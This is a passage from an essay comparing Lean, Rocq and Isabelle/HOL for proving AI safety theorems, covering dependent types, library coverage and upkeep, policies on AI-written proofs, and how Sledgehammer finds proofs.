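Definition policy (M : MDP) := forall s : state M, act M s.
```

A policy takes a state `s` and returns an element of `act s`. In a state without approval, that type has no element for sending email, so nobody can define a policy that sends email without approval.

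Schäffeler and Abdulaziz used a single type for all actions in Isabelle, together with a function that gives the set of actions permitted in each state:

```isabelle
(* simplified sketch *)
locale mdp =
  fixes acts  :: "'s ⇒ 'a set"
    and trans :: "'s ⇒ 'a ⇒ 's pmf"
  assumes nonempty: "⋀s. acts s ≠ {}"
begin
definition permitted :: "('s ⇒ 'a) ⇒ bool" where
  "permitted d ⟷ (∀s. d s ∈ acts s)"
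end
```

Here Isabelle accepts the definition of a policy that sends email without approval, but the policy isn't `permitted`. Theorems that depend on the restriction must include it as a hypothesis, and users have to prove it again for every policy they build out of others. For example, Schäffeler and Abdulaziz prove that a policy still satisfies the restriction when shifted by one step, and that only permitted actions occur in a run. They mark many such lemmas for automatic use, which reduces the extra work.

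It is also easy to leave out the condition that a decision rule chooses only enabled actions. Their development includes a more general version for arbitrary state spaces, where a comment states this condition but the formal definition below it requires only that the rule be measurable. The omission does no harm, because that file only constructs the probability space of runs, and the discrete version used for the main results includes the condition. But a separate action type for each state would have made the omission impossible.

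The dependent encoding has costs of its own. "The agent does the same thing in states s and t" is a simple equation in Isabelle. In Rocq the two actions have different types, so the user must first map both to a common set of names. Suppose a developer then withdraws permission to delete files in some states. In Isabelle the old and new policies still have the same type, and it is immediate that every policy permitted under the new rules was permitted under the old ones. In Rocq they have different types, and the user needs a conversion function and lemmas about it. Safety work often compares an agent before and after a restriction, so I would expect this to come up. (CertRL's main theorems each concern one fixed process and avoid it.)

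Isabelle can build some conditions into a type. Its type `pmf` contains only probability distributions, so theorems that use it never need a hypothesis that the probabilities add up to 1. CertRL does the same with a record that stores a proof of that fact. Isabelle users need a separate hypothesis only when the condition depends on a value, as "permitted in state s" depends on s.

Lean and Rocq users can also use the Isabelle encoding. *TorchLean* (2026) defines decision processes in Lean with one action space for all states. Its grid world offers the same four moves in every cell, and any move that would leave the grid is stopped at the border. Isabelle users can't make the action type depend on the state, so dependent type theory has an advantage for projects that want to do this.

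### Why n+1 and 1+n can give different types

In Lean and Rocq, "vector of length n" can be a type. A vector of length 1+n may not count as a vector of length n+1, even though the two numbers are equal.

Lean defines addition by recursion on the second number: n + 0 is n, and n + (m+1) is the successor of n + m. So Lean can compute that n+1 is the successor of n without knowing what n is. It can't simplify 1+n, because the first step depends on whether n is zero. Two expressions are definitionally equal if, roughly, this kind of computation makes them the same. The type checker relies on computation and doesn't use theorems, so it rejects the vector even though 1+n = n+1 is easy to prove by induction. Rocq defines addition by recursion on the first number, so it can simplify 1+n but not n+1. With specific numbers the order doesn't matter, since 1+2 and 2+1 both compute to 3.

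A user can convert the vector by citing the equation, but the conversion stays in the expression and later proofs have to deal with it. Lean's *Pitfalls of Programming with Dependent Types* shows how to avoid this when joining two vectors, by choosing a definition of addition that recurses the same way as the joining function. Lean's textbook calls programming with such types "the art of arranging for the right coincidences to occur". It also warns that functions for ordinary lists don't work on vectors, so somebody has to write a second library, and that complicated computations inside types slow down compilation. The textbook's current edition explains that because types can depend on how a function computes, rewriting the function can break code elsewhere even if its results stay the same.

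The restriction to computation is deliberate, because if any provable equation could make two types equal, no algorithm could always decide whether an expression was well typed. According to Paulson, people at first took this for granted, but around 1990 the consensus shifted towards a weaker equality that a machine can always check.

The check can still be slow, and Lean's version has a theoretical flaw. In a discussion started by Rute (2022), *What is the subject reduction debate?*, Mario Carneiro explained that Lean may accept x = y and y = z by computation but reject x = z. Some Rocq users dislike this because replacing part of an expression with something equal can then cause a type error that is very hard to debug. Patrick Massot, a mathematician, answered that nobody had seen this happen outside examples built to show it. Rocq has a similar flaw, and neither flaw is known to let anyone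 prove something false. Carneiro had run into the problem only a handful of times. He said that much more often, Lean checks x = y and y = z quickly but takes far too long to check x = z. A project that puts values in types should expect slow checking and can probably ignore the theoretical flaw.

In Isabelle, the length of a list is just a number in a hypothesis, and users can rewrite 1+n to n+1 anywhere. The drawback is that some natural types don't exist. For example, Morrison's *Why dependent type theory?* (2020) quotes a paper on manifolds in Isabelle that says it is impossible to define ℝⁿ as a type for variable n. John Harrison's workaround is to represent the dimension by a type with n elements. This works well for a theorem about one arbitrary dimension, but it is awkward when the dimension changes during the proof, as in an induction on n.

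### Paulson's case against dependent types

Paulson has worked with dependent types himself. Isabelle began as an implementation of Martin-Löf type theory, one of the original dependent type theories. Paulson recalls in *Why don't you use dependent types?* (2025) that the switch to the weaker equality wrecked most of his work in the area. In his 2026 post, he argues that dependent types trap beginners and burden the type checker, and that their own users avoid them. He writes that they are discouraged in Lean's Mathlib and in Rocq's Mathematical Components.

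The convention that x/0 = 0 supports Paulson's observation. The alternative is for division to take a third argument, a proof that the denominator isn't zero, but N. G. de Bruijn saw decades ago that the value of x/y would then depend on the proof. Still, the dependent types that experts avoid are mostly those that depend on proofs or on computed numbers, such as the length of a vector. Mathlib constantly uses other dependent types, such as the type of polynomials over a given ring. So Paulson's observation can help a new project decide which dependent types to avoid, but it isn't much of a reason to give them all up.

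Paulson's better evidence is what Isabelle users have formalized without dependent types. In *Why dependent type theory?* (2020), a Lean user suspected that master's-level algebraic geometry and homological algebra would be too inconvenient in higher-order logic. *Simple Type Theory is not too Simple* (Bordg, Paulson and Li, 2021) then reported an Isabelle formalization of schemes, the central objects of modern algebraic geometry. The work was part of ALEXANDRIA, a project on which Paulson had fully expected to get stuck. The team never did, and it also produced the first proof in any proof assistant that every field has an algebraically closed extension. Paulson says that critics then switched from calling dependent types necessary to claiming, without ever showing it, that they give nicer proofs.

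Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* claims an "overwhelming consensus" among mathematicians that dependent types suit formal mathematics better. Its only evidence for this consensus is Mathlib's success, which could equally be due to Lean's community and tools. Its better argument is that the type checker does many small membership proofs that users would otherwise do themselves, as the email example also shows. A contributor to *Why dependent type theory?* on Rocq's forum calls dependent types the natural setting for groups, rings and metric spaces. But the same thread mentions an algebra library in Agda, another dependently typed system, that took 50 minutes and 15 GB of memory to install. In *Why dependent type theory?*, Gordon (2020) quotes a message from Jason Gross, who was writing a thesis on slow proof assistants and traced a large class of bottlenecks in Coq to the use or misuse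 of dependent types.

Paulson has shown that higher-order logic is enough for much more mathematics than people expected. It is still unclear whether it is as convenient as dependent type theory, because none of these sources compares equally skilled teams formalizing the same large theory in both logics.

### Structures, and theorems about many of them

Mathematicians prove a theorem once for all vector spaces and then apply it to particular ones. A proof assistant must record that a particular object is a vector space and find that record when a user applies the theorem.

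All three systems have type classes, which attach structure to a type. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz made a type for bounded functions so that they could declare it a normed vector space and use Isabelle's existing theorems and notation for such spaces. In Isabelle, a class describes a single whole type, and a type can belong to a given class in only one way, so type classes are poorly suited to modelling two agents with different preferences over the same outcomes.

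Isabelle users turn to locales for such cases. A locale, such as `mdp` above, is a named context with fixed objects and assumptions. Once a user proves the assumptions for particular objects, all the locale's theorems apply to those objects. Locales can extend one another, as when Schäffeler's *Theory MDP_reward* adds a reward function and a discount factor to the basic decision process. Bordg and colleagues used locales instead of dependent types to formalize schemes. Paulson writes that the trick "is to stop forcing everything to be a type". For example, a group can be a set with an operation on it, and the set doesn't have to contain every element of a type.

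Rocq's Mathematical Components library relies on canonical structures. The `realFieldType` in the quantilizer sketch packages a type with its arithmetic and proofs of the usual laws. Once a user registers such a package for the rational numbers, for example, Rocq fills it in whenever a formula needs it. Mathlib mostly uses type classes instead. Lean's type classes are more flexible than Isabelle's because a class can involve several types, such as a field and a vector space over it.

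The logics differ most when a theorem is about many structures at once. In Lean and Rocq a structure is an ordinary value, so users can write a function from groups to groups, or define a family of spaces, one for each point of a surface. To avoid paradoxes, both systems sort types into levels called universes. Isabelle has no universes, and Paulson prefers it that way. An Isabelle theorem can hold for every type, but it can't quantify over types in the middle of the statement or collect structures on different types into one set.

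An Isabelle user may want to prove that some agent does well in every environment of a certain class. If the environments have different types of states, the user must first find one type large enough to represent them all. The natural numbers are enough for environments with countably many states. For very large collections, users can add the axioms of set theory to higher-order logic, but Paulson recalls only a couple of proofs that needed them. He doesn't claim that simple types will always be enough, and wrote in *Formalising Mathematics In Simple Type Theory* (2018) that every formal system can be outgrown.

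### Classical and constructive proofs

Classical mathematicians assume that every statement is either true or false. In constructive logic, a proof of "A or B" must show which one holds, and a proof that something exists must provide a way to find it. For example, a classical mathematician can assert without further argument that a policy either reaches a forbidden state or never does. A constructive proof would have to include a method for telling which, and no such method exists if the policy can be any program.

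Isabelle/HOL is classical. Lean's core logic is not, but according to Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its standard library, Mathlib and its tactics all use the axiom of choice freely. The axiom is also optional in Rocq, where many users have preferred to do without it. Paulson thinks this preference held Rocq back and left mathematics to Lean. Rocq also lacks functional extensionality, the rule that two functions are equal if they agree on every input, unless the user adds it as an axiom. Lean already has the rule, as Freek Wiedijk noted in a comparison that Paulson (2020) quotes in *Questions on proof assistants*. Axioms are easy to add in Rocq, and Vajjha and colleagues used both classical reasoning and functional extensionality in CertRL, so Rocq's constructive logic is no reason to rule it out for safety theorems.

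Constructive proofs help when someone wants to run them. A constructive proof that every finite decision process has an optimal policy contains a procedure for finding one, and Rocq can extract that procedure as a program, though possibly a very slow one. But according to Carneiro, once a Lean definition uses an added axiom, an expression for a number may no longer compute to an actual number.

Verified programs don't require constructive proofs, though. Isabelle's code generator translates function definitions and ignores the proofs, so Schäffeler and Abdulaziz could use classical reasoning throughout. Lean and Rocq users can work the same way. In the 2020 mailing-list discussion, a computer scientist told mathematicians that they might "miss a trick" by ignoring constructive methods now that computing is such an important application (*Why dependent type theory?*). I don't think ignoring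 constructive methods would matter much for most verified safety software.

### Structured proofs, tactic scripts and human audit

Here is one argument in two styles. It shows that the greedy policy, which picks the best action according to the optimal values, achieves those values itself. As a tactic script in Rocq, simplified from CertRL:

```coq
(* simplified sketch *)
apply le_antisym.
- apply value_le_best.
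- apply coinduction_ge.
  now rewrite greedy_attains_best.
```

And in Isabelle's Isar:

```isabelle
(* uncompiled sketch *)
theorem "val greedy = best"
proof (rule antisym)
  show "val greedy ≤ best" by (rule value_le_best)
next
  have "best ≤ bellman greedy best"
    by (simp add: greedy_attains_best)
  then show "best ≤ val greedy" by (rule coinduction_ge)
qed
```

The proofs use the same lemmas. The Isar version also states what each step establishes, so a reader can follow it on paper. To follow the Rocq script, a reader has to replay it and watch the goals change.

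This difference in readability has little to do with the logic. HOL Light has essentially the same logic as Isabelle/HOL, but the sample proof in Paulson (2017), *Porting HOL Light's Multivariate Analysis Library*, is a chain of capitalised commands that few people could follow without running it. Conversely, Lean users can state intermediate claims and nest proof blocks, and Paulson urges them to do so more often. A safety project could make this a style rule.

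Paulson says that the rise of AI makes legibility matter more. AI-written proofs tend to be messy, but in what he calls his limited experience with Claude, the Isabelle ones are well structured, so he can follow them and look for simplifications. Legibility helps anyone who has to maintain a proof or learn from it, but it helps less in an audit, where the main question is still whether the statement means what it should. Zhang notes that there is no general way to automate that judgement. Li's utility theorem, for example, had the wrong continuity axiom, and a more readable proof would not have fixed that.

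A readable proof can sometimes expose a bad statement. In the quantilizer example, a typing error made the hypotheses contradict each other. A structured proof that relied on the contradiction would probably contain a line claiming `False`, which an auditor would question. But an automatic prover could use the same contradiction to finish the proof in one step, and the reader would see nothing odd. An auditor should therefore read proofs mainly when a result seems too strong or too easy.

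Isabelle checks every claim in an Isar proof, so those claims are much better documentation than readable comments, which no software checks. In Schäffeler's file, for example, a comment says that the discount factor is less than 1, but the locale it describes assumes only that the factor isn't negative.

### Which safety projects would notice?

The choice of logic would make little difference to a team proving the quantilizer bound or a debate theorem with finitely many outcomes, or to one working on a single decision process with a fixed list of actions.

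The difference between the logics matters when a team verifies neural networks whose layers have different widths. In Lean or Rocq, types can guarantee that each layer's output fits the next layer's input, but the team may then have to convert between widths that are provably but not definitionally equal. In Isabelle, the team needs explicit hypotheses about lengths to get the same guarantee. For networks loaded from a file, I would keep the widths out of the types even in Lean, because nobody knows the widths until the file is read.

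The choice of logic matters most for general theories of agents, such as theorems about all environments, games in which each player has a different type of action, or ways of combining world models with different state spaces. Lean or Rocq would suit these better than Isabelle. Isabelle's simpler types suit a project that tries out many small ethical theories, as LogiKEy's users do, partly because automatic provers work better with such types. Rocq is the first option to consider for a team that wants to extract programs directly from its proofs.

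## What do the libraries offer a safety project, and who keeps them working?

For most safety projects, the library matters more than the logic. A team can start on its own theorem if the library already includes definitions such as conditional expectation or Nash equilibrium, with the usual lemmas proved. Otherwise, it may spend months on textbook material first. Either way, the team depends on the library's maintainers, because a change to one definition can break every proof that uses it.

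### One library, one archive and many packages

Mathlib's maintainers run it as a single library in which any part should work with any other, so they want one definition of each concept, usually a very general one. For example, Mathlib has no separate definition of a vector space, because vector spaces are a special case of modules, whose scalars need not allow division (Rothgang, 2026, *Introduction to Mathlib*). Newcomers have to learn such conventions before they can find much, although one search tool, LeanSearch, accepts ordinary English. Because they share definitions, two teams that build on the same version of Mathlib can usually combine their results.

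Some library conventions could mislead a safety team. For example, Mathlib and Isabelle both set the ordinary integral of a function that isn't integrable to 0. Suppose an agent causes a loss of 2ⁿ dollars with probability 2⁻ⁿ, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each possible loss adds 1 to the average, so the expected loss is infinite. The ordinary integral gives 0, so the team could prove a theorem that the expected loss is at most 0.2. The team can avoid this by either assuming that the loss is integrable or using the integral for nonnegative functions, which can be infinite.

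Isabelle users keep their formal mathematics in two places, the distribution and the Archive of Formal Proofs (AFP). The distribution comes with Isabelle and contains general-purpose material, which about 15 people maintain. The AFP holds more specialised work. For example, basic complex analysis is in the distribution and the Riemann zeta function is in the AFP, according to *The Archive of Formal Proofs*, a 2025 talk by Eberl, an AFP editor. AFP authors choose their own definitions and may build on other entries, as Schäffeler and Abdulaziz built on Hölzl's theory of decision processes. However, most entries are not used by any other entry.

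This freedom leaves some of the archive disorganized. General facts about polynomials in several variables are scattered across half a dozen entries that use them for other purposes. An author who wants those facts must import an unrelated entry or copy them, and Eberl says the problem isn't bad enough for anyone to fix.

Rocq has no counterpart to either Mathlib or the AFP. Its standard library covers the basics, and Mathematical Components, which grew out of the proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem, is strongest in algebra. Most other mathematics is in independent packages. Eberl says the Rocq packages together are much bigger than the AFP, but are not all compatible and contain much duplication. He is an Isabelle developer, but the duplicated probability theory in CertRL supports his point about duplication. The choice of real analysis package matters for a new project, since a theorem about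 one package's real numbers doesn't directly apply to another's.

### How large are they?

Mathlib and the AFP have about the same number of theorems, but the AFP has almost three times as many lines. Mathlib's line count comes from the *Roadmap* for the year from October 2025 by the Mathlib Initiative, a programme that supports the library's upkeep. The other figures below come from Rothgang and Eberl.

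| | Mathlib | AFP |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems or lemmas | 285,000 (August 2026) | 300,000 (2025) |
| Definitions | 135,000 (August 2026) | No figure given |
| Lines | Over 1.9 million (October 2025) | 5.3 million (2025) |
| People | 770 contributors (August 2026) | 566 authors (2025) |
| Separate entries | None | 929 (2025) |

Both libraries are growing quickly. Mathlib had 44,038 theorems and 132 contributors at the end of 2020, according to *2021*, a year-end review by the Lean community. Both numbers have since grown about sixfold. An undated copy of the community's *Mathlib statistics* page shows 220,675 theorems and 588 contributors. The Archive of Formal Proofs (AFP) had about 64,500 lemmas in April 2015. An old copy of its *Statistics* page lists 709 entries by 430 authors, and Eberl expected it to reach 1,000 entries in 2026. Much of the AFP's growth this year comes from very few people.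 Its index lists more than thirty entries for 2026 by one team of three.

Neither lines nor theorems are a good measure of what a library covers:

- Many of Mathlib's theorems and definitions are generated automatically, for example when a user declares a new structure.
- In November 2025, only about 1.25 million of the 1.93 million lines in Mathlib's Lean files were code. The rest were comments and blank lines.
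- About 60% of the AFP's lines are proofs, so its size depends heavily on how much detail authors write out. Isar proofs take more space than terse scripts.
- The same lemma may appear in several AFP entries, whereas Mathlib's reviewers try to keep one copy.
- The AFP's total leaves out Isabelle's distribution, which has another 900,000 lines, including 176,000 on analysis. Mathlib's total includes its own basic analysis.

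Freek Wiedijk's list of 100 well-known theorems avoids these problems. When Eberl spoke, Isabelle users had proved 92 of them, Lean users 82 and Rocq users 79. But most of the list is classical mathematics that a safety project will never need.

### Is the mathematics of alignment there?

Alignment theory relies heavily on probability. Conditional expectation is the average of a quantity given what is known so far. A martingale is a sequence of random quantities whose expected next value, given the past, equals the current value. Martingales are used in many proofs that a learner's errors shrink to zero. A Markov kernel assigns a probability distribution to each input, so it can describe the transitions of a decision process even when the state space is infinite. Some work on agents also needs provability logic, because the agents reason about their own proofs or each other's programs. Provability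 logic deals with statements such as "this system can prove that it is safe".

The table lists long-established files and packages, along with recent work on games, as starting points. It was not checked against the newest releases, so some names may have changed. Items marked "Not checked" may still exist.

| Topic | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure-theoretic probability | Mathlib: `MeasureTheory/Measure/ProbabilityMeasure` | Distribution: `Probability_Measure` | MathComp-Analysis |
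| Conditional expectation | Mathlib: `MeasureTheory/Function/ConditionalExpectation` | Distribution: `Conditional_Expectation` | FormalML |
| Martingales | Mathlib: `Probability/Martingale` | AFP: *Martingales* | FormalML |
| Markov kernels | Mathlib: `Probability/Kernel` | Distribution: `Giry_Monad` | MathComp-Analysis |
| Information theory | Mathlib: `InformationTheory/KullbackLeibler` | Distribution: `Information` | infotheo |
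| Game theory | Separate projects on Nash equilibria and on ordinal games; Mathlib not checked | AFP: *Nash Equilibria for Finite Games* | Kuhn's theorem on finite sequential games |
| Fixed-point theorems | Banach in Mathlib: `Topology/MetricSpace/Contracting`; Brouwer in a separate project | Distribution: `Brouwer_Fixpoint` | Banach, used in CertRL; Brouwer not checked |
| Computability | Mathlib: `Computability/Halting` | AFP: *Universal Turing Machine*, *The Busy Beaver Function* | Coq Library of Undecidability Proofs |
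| Provability logic | Foundation, a separate library | AFP: Gödel's incompleteness theorems; provability logic itself not checked | Not checked |

Among the Rocq libraries, MathComp-Analysis extends Mathematical Components to analysis, infotheo builds on both, and IBM's FormalML contains CertRL. A team that needs both martingales, from FormalML, and information theory, from infotheo, would have to connect packages with different foundations.

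All three systems have good basic coverage of probability, and the AFP's coverage is still growing. dblp's *Archive of Formal Proofs, Volume 2025* (2025) lists two entries on differential privacy, by different authors, and one on negatively associated random variables. Even a well-covered topic may lack the lemma a project needs, as Zhang found with conditional expectation in Mathlib.

The formalization of game theory is much newer. *Nash Equilibria for Finite Games in Isabelle/HOL* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) defines best responses, dominant strategies and equilibria in reusable form. It also verifies that matching pennies has no equilibrium in which each player picks a definite action. In this game, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ, so one of them always wants to change. The paper then proves that every finite game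 has an equilibrium if players may randomise, using Brouwer's theorem that a continuous map from a simplex to itself leaves some point unmoved.

Two months later, Lyu and Li (2026), in *Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean*, proved both Brouwer's theorem and the existence of equilibria in Lean. The last step uses a map due to Nash. Let σᵢ(a) be the probability that player i picks action a, and let gᵢ(a) be what player i would gain by switching to a for certain, or 0 if there is no gain. The map moves probability towards the actions that would do better:

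$$\sigma_i'(a) = \frac{\sigma_i(a) + g_i(a)}{1 + \sum_b g_i(b)}.$$

Brouwer's theorem implies that the map leaves some strategy profile unchanged. At that profile, gᵢ(a) = σᵢ(a)Gᵢ, where Gᵢ is the sum of player i's gains. Every player gives positive probability to at least one action that does no better than their average. That action's gain is 0, so Gᵢ must be 0. No player can then gain by switching, so the profile is an equilibrium.

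A safety team should check which notion of equilibrium a library uses. Villalobos's *Discrete Game Theory* also computes Nash equilibria in Lean, but without real numbers or probabilities. It replaces mixed strategies with sets of actions. One set dominates another only if each of its actions beats every action in the other, whatever allowed action the opponent takes. In matching pennies, both players can end up with the set {heads, tails}, but the method can't specify that they choose each half the time. The approach suits a project where the team knows only which outcomes each agent prefers, but it wouldn't help prove a bound on a probability or an expected cost.

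Mathlib's coverage of games and computability may also grow more slowly than its coverage of probability. Rothgang calls Mathlib's scope controversial and gives combinatorial game theory and computability as two of his test cases. What the maintainers accept depends partly on whether they have the expertise and time to review it.

### Who repairs a proof when the library changes?

In the Archive of Formal Proofs (AFP), whoever breaks an entry has to fix it. Servers rebuild all but the slowest entries after every change to the distribution or the archive. According to Eberl, breakage is common, nobody treats it as a big problem, and repairs usually take no more than a week or two. However, the AFP's *Entry Submission* page formally requires authors to agree to maintain their entry or nominate somebody who will, because the Isabelle developers can only assist. Eberl thinks it would be unrealistic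 to expect authors to do this indefinitely.

Entries need many repairs. Tobias Nipkow (2017), in *AFP statistics*, estimated that about half the lines in an entry change over time, though he couldn't remember exactly what the figure measured. For a safety team whose grant ends after a year, free repairs are a strong reason to submit. But even a small improvement to the Isabelle distribution can break many entries, which discourages developers from making it. The arrangement also depends on servers in a Munich research group that will soon close.

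Eberl says Isabelle projects outside the AFP soon stop working unless a company or a large research group supports them. His example is Jeremy Avigad's landmark proof of the prime number theorem, which fell behind as Isabelle changed.

Lean projects outside Mathlib face similar work, but they can postpone it. Mathlib's own files stay consistent because nobody can merge a change until the library builds. A project that depends on Mathlib specifies the exact version it uses, so changes to Mathlib don't break it until the team updates. But a team that waits can't use new lemmas or combine its work with a project on a newer version, and it will have more to repair when it does update. Irving's debate proof is now in this position.

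None of these sources measures how often a Mathlib update breaks dependent projects. The AI-written library Tau Ceti gives some idea of the effort needed to keep up. Every hour, a program looks for a recent Mathlib version that builds, proposes updating to it, and keeps that version as the target while AI agents repair whatever has broken. Most safety teams could manage with an update every month or two, but they should plan for the work.

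Rocq is between these two arrangements. Its developers test changes against a selection of outside projects and help repair any that break. The Rocq Platform is a curated collection of packages that work together. Maintainers of other packages make their own repairs, so it is worth checking that a package supports a recent version of Rocq before building on it.

### What does it take to be accepted?

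To add something to Mathlib, a contributor opens a pull request, a proposed change that anyone can examine and comment on. Mathlib's 28 maintainers make the final decisions, and another 32 reviewers can recommend a request to them. Contributors must follow the library's style and naming rules, and reviewers may ask for a more general definition or weaker hypotheses. Rothgang advises newcomers to start small and later aim for 100 to 200 lines per request. At that size, Zhang's development of about 10,000 lines would need 50 to 100 requests.

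Reviews can take a long time. The Mathlib Initiative aims to respond within a week in 90% of review rounds, but this is a target, and a pull request may go through several rounds. *mathlib contributions* reports that in October 2025 its author, who had made the fifth-largest number of changes over the previous two years, had 80 pull requests awaiting review. They contained some 6,000 lines of new mathematics, compared with 8,000 already merged. A safety team can't let its schedule depend on this queue, so it would do better to keep its definitions of agents and overseers in its own project and offer Mathlib only the general lemmas.

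The AFP accepts a whole development at once, usually after a few days to several weeks. The entry must run on the current release, contain no `sorry` and cite the books or papers behind its proofs. Authors can add material later but should avoid changing what other entries use. The editors prefer structured proofs but don't require them. They reject trivial work, but an entry needn't be new or especially important.

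This makes the AFP a good place to keep a safety proof but a weak check on what the proof means. Usually one editor reviews an entry without outside help. Eberl says the editors lack the time and expertise to guarantee that an entry formalizes what its author claims. An editor who didn't specialize in decision theory could easily have missed the fault in the continuity axiom of Li's utility theorem. Mathlib's reviewers check definitions much more closely, but they are mathematicians and have no special knowledge of AI oversight. A safety project therefore needs to find its own reviewers for its central definitions, whichever library it uses.

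In Rocq, anyone can publish a package. Mathematical Components reviews what goes into its own library, but no central body judges the rest.

### The newer Lean libraries

Since 2025, people have started several Lean libraries for subjects that Mathlib doesn't cover fully. The one most relevant to safety is CSLib, for computer science. *CSLib* (2026) argues that computer science has had no universal formalized library comparable to Mathlib. Barrett (2026) launched the project in February in *Official Announcement* and divided it into two parts. The first is a library of essential concepts, and the second is meant to support program verification. The universal library is still a plan, but CSLib's early files cover automata, the lambda calculus and systems that move between states by labelled steps. These would help model an AI agent that calls tools, or a protocol between several agents.

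According to Lean FRO, StatLib, a library for mathematical statistics, launched in June 2026. Fortune announced EconLib the same month, in which the company Axiom formalizes economic theory. StatLib could eventually provide sampling bounds for evaluations, and EconLib could provide theorems about incentives. Lean FRO gives only the libraries' subjects, so a project should check that the theorem it needs is there before planning to use either one.

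AI systems write and review all the code in Tau Ceti, a library started in July 2026. People write the roadmaps for what to formalize and the rubrics that the AI reviewers follow. Under these rubrics, the reviewers look for wrong formalizations and for statements that are true only because nothing satisfies their hypotheses. Reviewers run these checks from the command line for now, because the automatic system is switched off. A single pull request may contain as many as 3,000 added lines, far more than Mathlib's reviewers would want to see at once.

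Lean's home page lists Burnside's theorem, Carathéodory's boundary extension theorem and Schur–Weyl duality among Tau Ceti's recent results. The roadmaps are plans for topics such as partial differential equations, reductive groups and knot theory, and none of them is about probability, games or logic. A safety team could propose its own roadmap, but contributors normally pay for the AI systems that carry it out. Reservoir's *TauCeti* page lists nine packages that depend on the library. Safety researchers could copy one of these, Epsilon Eridani, which uses the same division of labour in a library that also builds on formalized physics.

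Tau Ceti's founders concede that AI-written definitions are untrustworthy at first. They hope that trust will grow as people prove more theorems from the definitions and connect them to other parts of mathematics. That hope is reasonable for group theory, where a wrong definition soon conflicts with known results, but less reassuring for a new definition of a safe agent, because there are few known results to test it against.

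A team with a finished proof can submit it to Lean Pool, which accepts complete projects written by people or AI systems. Rothgang compares it to the AFP and warns that its projects may contain duplicate or conflicting definitions.

### Can AI-written proofs go into the libraries?

Mathlib accepts AI-written code if the contributor discloses it, but contributors may not use AI to write comments on GitHub or the community's chat. The maintainers label pull requests generated by language models and are discussing further rules. Rothgang says many contributors mean well but submit code they don't understand, then use a language model to answer the reviewer's questions. Reviewers can spend hours on these pull requests without teaching anyone anything. He also says AI-generated code isn't good enough for Mathlib as it stands. A safety team that uses AI should therefore have a member who understands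 the code and can answer for it.

Other Lean projects came to similar rules for other reasons. In January, Tao (2026) proposed in *Disclosure of AI tools in PRs* that contributors to a project on the prime number theorem say which proofs were partly AI-generated and which tools they used. One benefit he mentions is that people training future systems could tell human code from AI code.

Disclosure doesn't solve the shortage of reviewers. In *sloplib*, Buzzard (2026) wrote in February that most maintainers seemed "kind of horrified" at the idea of letting AI write Mathlib. He asked what the problem was, since he needed a lot of elliptic curve theory and progress was slow. He expected AI systems to produce it in badly written Lean, with proofs perhaps ten times too long. In *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, thequantummilkman describes a proposal by Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin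 for a separate library, "merely true", that would require only that its contents be proved, regardless of duplication, generality or documentation. Tau Ceti also keeps AI-written work out of Mathlib's queue but sets a higher standard, since its reviewers check for reuse and good design. Its contributors won't submit its code to Mathlib, though Mathlib's contributors may adapt it.

The AFP has no submission rules about AI, so an AI-written entry has to meet the same requirements as any other, and its authors have the same duty to maintain it. In Rocq, each package's maintainers can set their own policy on AI, so a team that wants to contribute to several packages should ask the maintainers of each one first.

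## How much proof work can Sledgehammer and its counterparts do?

A project can use a lemma from Mathlib or the Archive of Formal Proofs only if somebody finds it. A hammer automates this search. It picks lemmas that look relevant to a goal, passes them to automatic provers, and rebuilds any proof they find so that the kernel can check it. Isabelle's hammer, Sledgehammer, came out in 2007. In *My Life with an Automatic Theorem Prover* (2014), Blanchette called it an essential part of most users' workflow. Sledgehammer can prove about half of the individual goals in typical Isabelle developments. Rocq and Lean also have hammers, and their published success rates are mostly lower, but differences between the tests affect the comparison.

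### How Sledgehammer finds a proof

The key step of the quantilizer bound concerns a single action. An Isabelle user could state it and call Sledgehammer like this:

```isabelle
(* uncompiled sketch *)
have "p a * c a ≤ g a * c a / q"
  if "p a ≤ g a / q" and "0 ≤ c a" for a
  using that sledgehammer
```

What follows is an illustration worked out by hand, not the output of a run.

Sledgehammer uses filters to select relevant lemmas from the thousands available at this point. *Seventeen Provers Under the Hammer* (Desharnais, Vukmirović and colleagues, 2022) describes these filters. The simplest starts with the symbols in the goal, such as ≤, multiplication and division. It selects lemmas that share many of these symbols and contain few others, adds their other symbols to its list, and repeats until it has enough lemmas. Another filter learns from earlier proofs. This goal needs only two lemmas,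 `mult_right_mono`, which multiplies both sides of an inequality by a nonnegative number, and `times_divide_eq_left`, which turns (g/q)·c into (g·c)/q.

Sledgehammer translates the goal because many automatic provers use first-order logic, which is simpler than Isabelle's and doesn't treat functions as values. The lemma `mult_right_mono` holds for many kinds of numbers, so Sledgehammer makes a copy of it for the reals. In most output formats, multiplication becomes a symbol with no built-in meaning, and the prover can use only the facts about it in the selected lemmas. Solvers such as Z3 can also receive the problem in a format with built-in arithmetic. Sledgehammer also negates the goal, because the provers work by looking for a contradiction.

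Sledgehammer runs several provers because they find different proofs. In this example, a prover can combine the two hypotheses with `mult_right_mono` to get p(a)c(a) ≤ (g(a)/q)c(a). It can then rewrite the right-hand side with the other lemma to get a result that contradicts the negated goal.

Sledgehammer may send a prover several hundred lemmas, of which the proof uses only a few. It keeps those and can test whether the proof still works with fewer.

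**Rebuilding the proof.** The outside prover might have a bug, or the translation might have lost something, so Sledgehammer gives the short list of lemmas to Metis, a slower prover inside Isabelle that produces a proof the kernel can check. In *Sledgehammer: Judgement Day* (2010), Böhme and Nipkow found that successful Metis proofs used two or three facts on average and took well under a second. The user keeps one line that calls Metis with those lemmas, so the finished file doesn't need the outside provers.

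The full bound is harder, because a sum in Isabelle is an operation applied to a function. In Böhme and Nipkow's 2010 tests, Sledgehammer did worst on a theory about the fast Fourier transform. They suspected that functions used this way were the cause, and only one of the goals Sledgehammer proved there contained a sum. Some newer provers handle functions directly, but it is still sensible to prove the inequality for one action first and then apply Isabelle's lemma that sums preserve inequalities.

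### Finding counterexamples with Nitpick and Quickcheck

When Sledgehammer fails, the user usually can't tell whether the goal is false or just difficult, because the provers run out of time on both. Isabelle has two other tools, Quickcheck and Nitpick, that find false goals by searching for counterexamples. Quickcheck runs the definitions on many small or random inputs. Nitpick limits each type to a few elements and searches with a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, so it can handle some definitions that can't be executed.

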